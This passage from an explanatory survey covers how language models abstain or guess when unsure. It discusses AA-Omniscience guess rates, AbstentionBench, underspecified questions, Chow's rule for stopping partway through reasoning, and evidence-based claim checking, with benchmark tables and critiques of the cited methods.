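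|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Opus has the highest accuracy, but Carbon scores best at the two middle thresholds and Argon scores best at t = 0.9. However, the models were not given these thresholds, and Opus might abstain more if it were given the nine-point penalty for an error. The table also shows that guess rate differs from selective risk. Opus guessed on half of the questions it couldn't answer, but only about 21% of the answers it gave were wrong.

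Each model's guess rate is measured on a different set of questions, those that the model failed. The questions a more accurate model fails are harder, which may make it easier or more difficult for the model to detect that it lacks the answer.

Guess rates can change quickly from one model to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the test. The October update removed public questions and ones that had become too easy, but GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed, so its successor's 59% looks like a real increase. When the test began in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models gave barely more right answers than wrong ones.

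The company's overall ranking also no longer counts accuracy alone. It gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the guess rate a weight of 5%. With Argon's figures, answering one more question raises the total only if the answer has at least a 50% chance of being right. With Opus's figures, the threshold is about 84%.

### Questions that nobody could answer

A question may also have no answer as it stands, because a detail is missing or a premise is false. AbstentionBench (2025) collected such questions from 20 datasets and tested 20 models. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and extra training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average. Those models are now old. The AA-Omniscience results show that newer ones can decline far more often when they lack a fact, but recognising a faulty question is a different skill.

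More recent evidence suggests that language models rarely acknowledge missing details when they answer a question. *Wrong with Confidence* included questions that did not say which person or thing they were about. When models answered anyway, they were wrong 52% of the time. They hedged 27.3% of these wrong answers, compared with 22.3% of wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of 471 answers mentioned the missing detail or said what the model had assumed. Some models asked for clarification instead, which is hard to score on a test that counts only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

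### Stopping partway through an answer

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it reaches an answer, so a system can also abstain partway through. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives a right answer a reward of 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention r. After each token, the system applies Chow's rule with c = 1 − r. It estimates the probability that the final answer will be right, given the text so far, and abstains if this is below r.

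If the probabilities are exact, the rule never does worse on average than always finishing, or than deciding from the question alone. But it can do worse than a rule that waits. Suppose r = 0.5 and the chance of success has fallen to 0.4. If the next step will change that chance to either 0.8 or 0, with equal probability, then stopping now earns 0.5, while waiting earns (0.8 + 0.5)/2 = 0.65 on average.

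Davidov and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal only if no other model that always answers could beat the underlying model. With these rewards, an underlying model that met this condition would already solve every problem that has a correct answer. They also say in their introduction that a lower r gives higher selective accuracy, but the reverse should normally be true, since a lower r means fewer abstentions.

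In practice, a small two-layer head estimates the probability from the model's internal features. Training it requires many finished attempts marked right or wrong, which is easiest in fields such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the results at 90% abstention were:

| Model | Accuracy, answering everything | Selective accuracy, best rival method | Selective accuracy, stopping partway |
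|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 | 43% | 75% | 91% |

Out of every 100 problems, Phi-3 would finish ten attempts and get about six right. It would have solved about ten of the other 90 if it had finished them. With a perfect ranking, all ten finished answers would be right, so the head's ranking is still far from ideal for this model. Both models are small and well behind the current leaders.

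Deciding from the question alone saves the most computation, because the model writes nothing when it abstains. Stopping partway kept 63% to 86% of that saving when the system abstained on 10% of problems, and 92% to 95% when it abstained on 90%.

### Checking an answer against evidence

For scientific claims, a system can base its confidence on documents instead of the model's own probabilities. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, have a language model split a claim into conditions and mark the critical ones. A separate checker compares each condition with every sentence of evidence. A condition's margin is the highest probability of support from any one sentence minus the highest probability of contradiction from any one sentence. The system accepts a claim if the evidence supports all critical conditions, refutes it if the evidence contradicts any of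 them, and otherwise returns "not enough information".

The confidence score is the largest absolute margin among the critical conditions, and the system abstains when the score is too low. Abdaljalil and colleagues report that abstaining this way greatly reduced errors at moderate coverage for six language models, whose accuracy differed little when they answered every question.

Using the largest margin is odd, however. If one critical condition has a margin of 0.93 and another barely passes the test for support, the system accepts the claim with a confidence of 0.93, even though the verdict depends on the weaker condition. The smallest margin would be a more natural score for accepted claims.

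### Hard questions and real shifts

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience contain hard questions, but they don't test distribution shift, because nobody chose a threshold on one kind of question and applied it to another. Questions with missing details or false premises are closer to new-class shift, since any direct answer is unjustified.

Two of the newer methods were tested on data unlike their training data. Davidov and colleagues tested their head on a different mathematics dataset from the one used to train it, which is a mild shift. Abdaljalil and colleagues applied the evidence checker, which was trained on general text, to scientific and biomedical claims without further training. The language models in that study may well have seen similar claims before, so the shift mainly affects the checker.

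Kamath and colleagues' older experiment was better controlled, because they trained the question-answering model on one known dataset and tested it on a mix of questions from that dataset and others. This is hard to repeat with the leading models, whose developers rarely disclose the training data. When such a model guesses on an obscure question, outsiders usually can't tell whether the fact was missing from the training data or the model failed to recall it.
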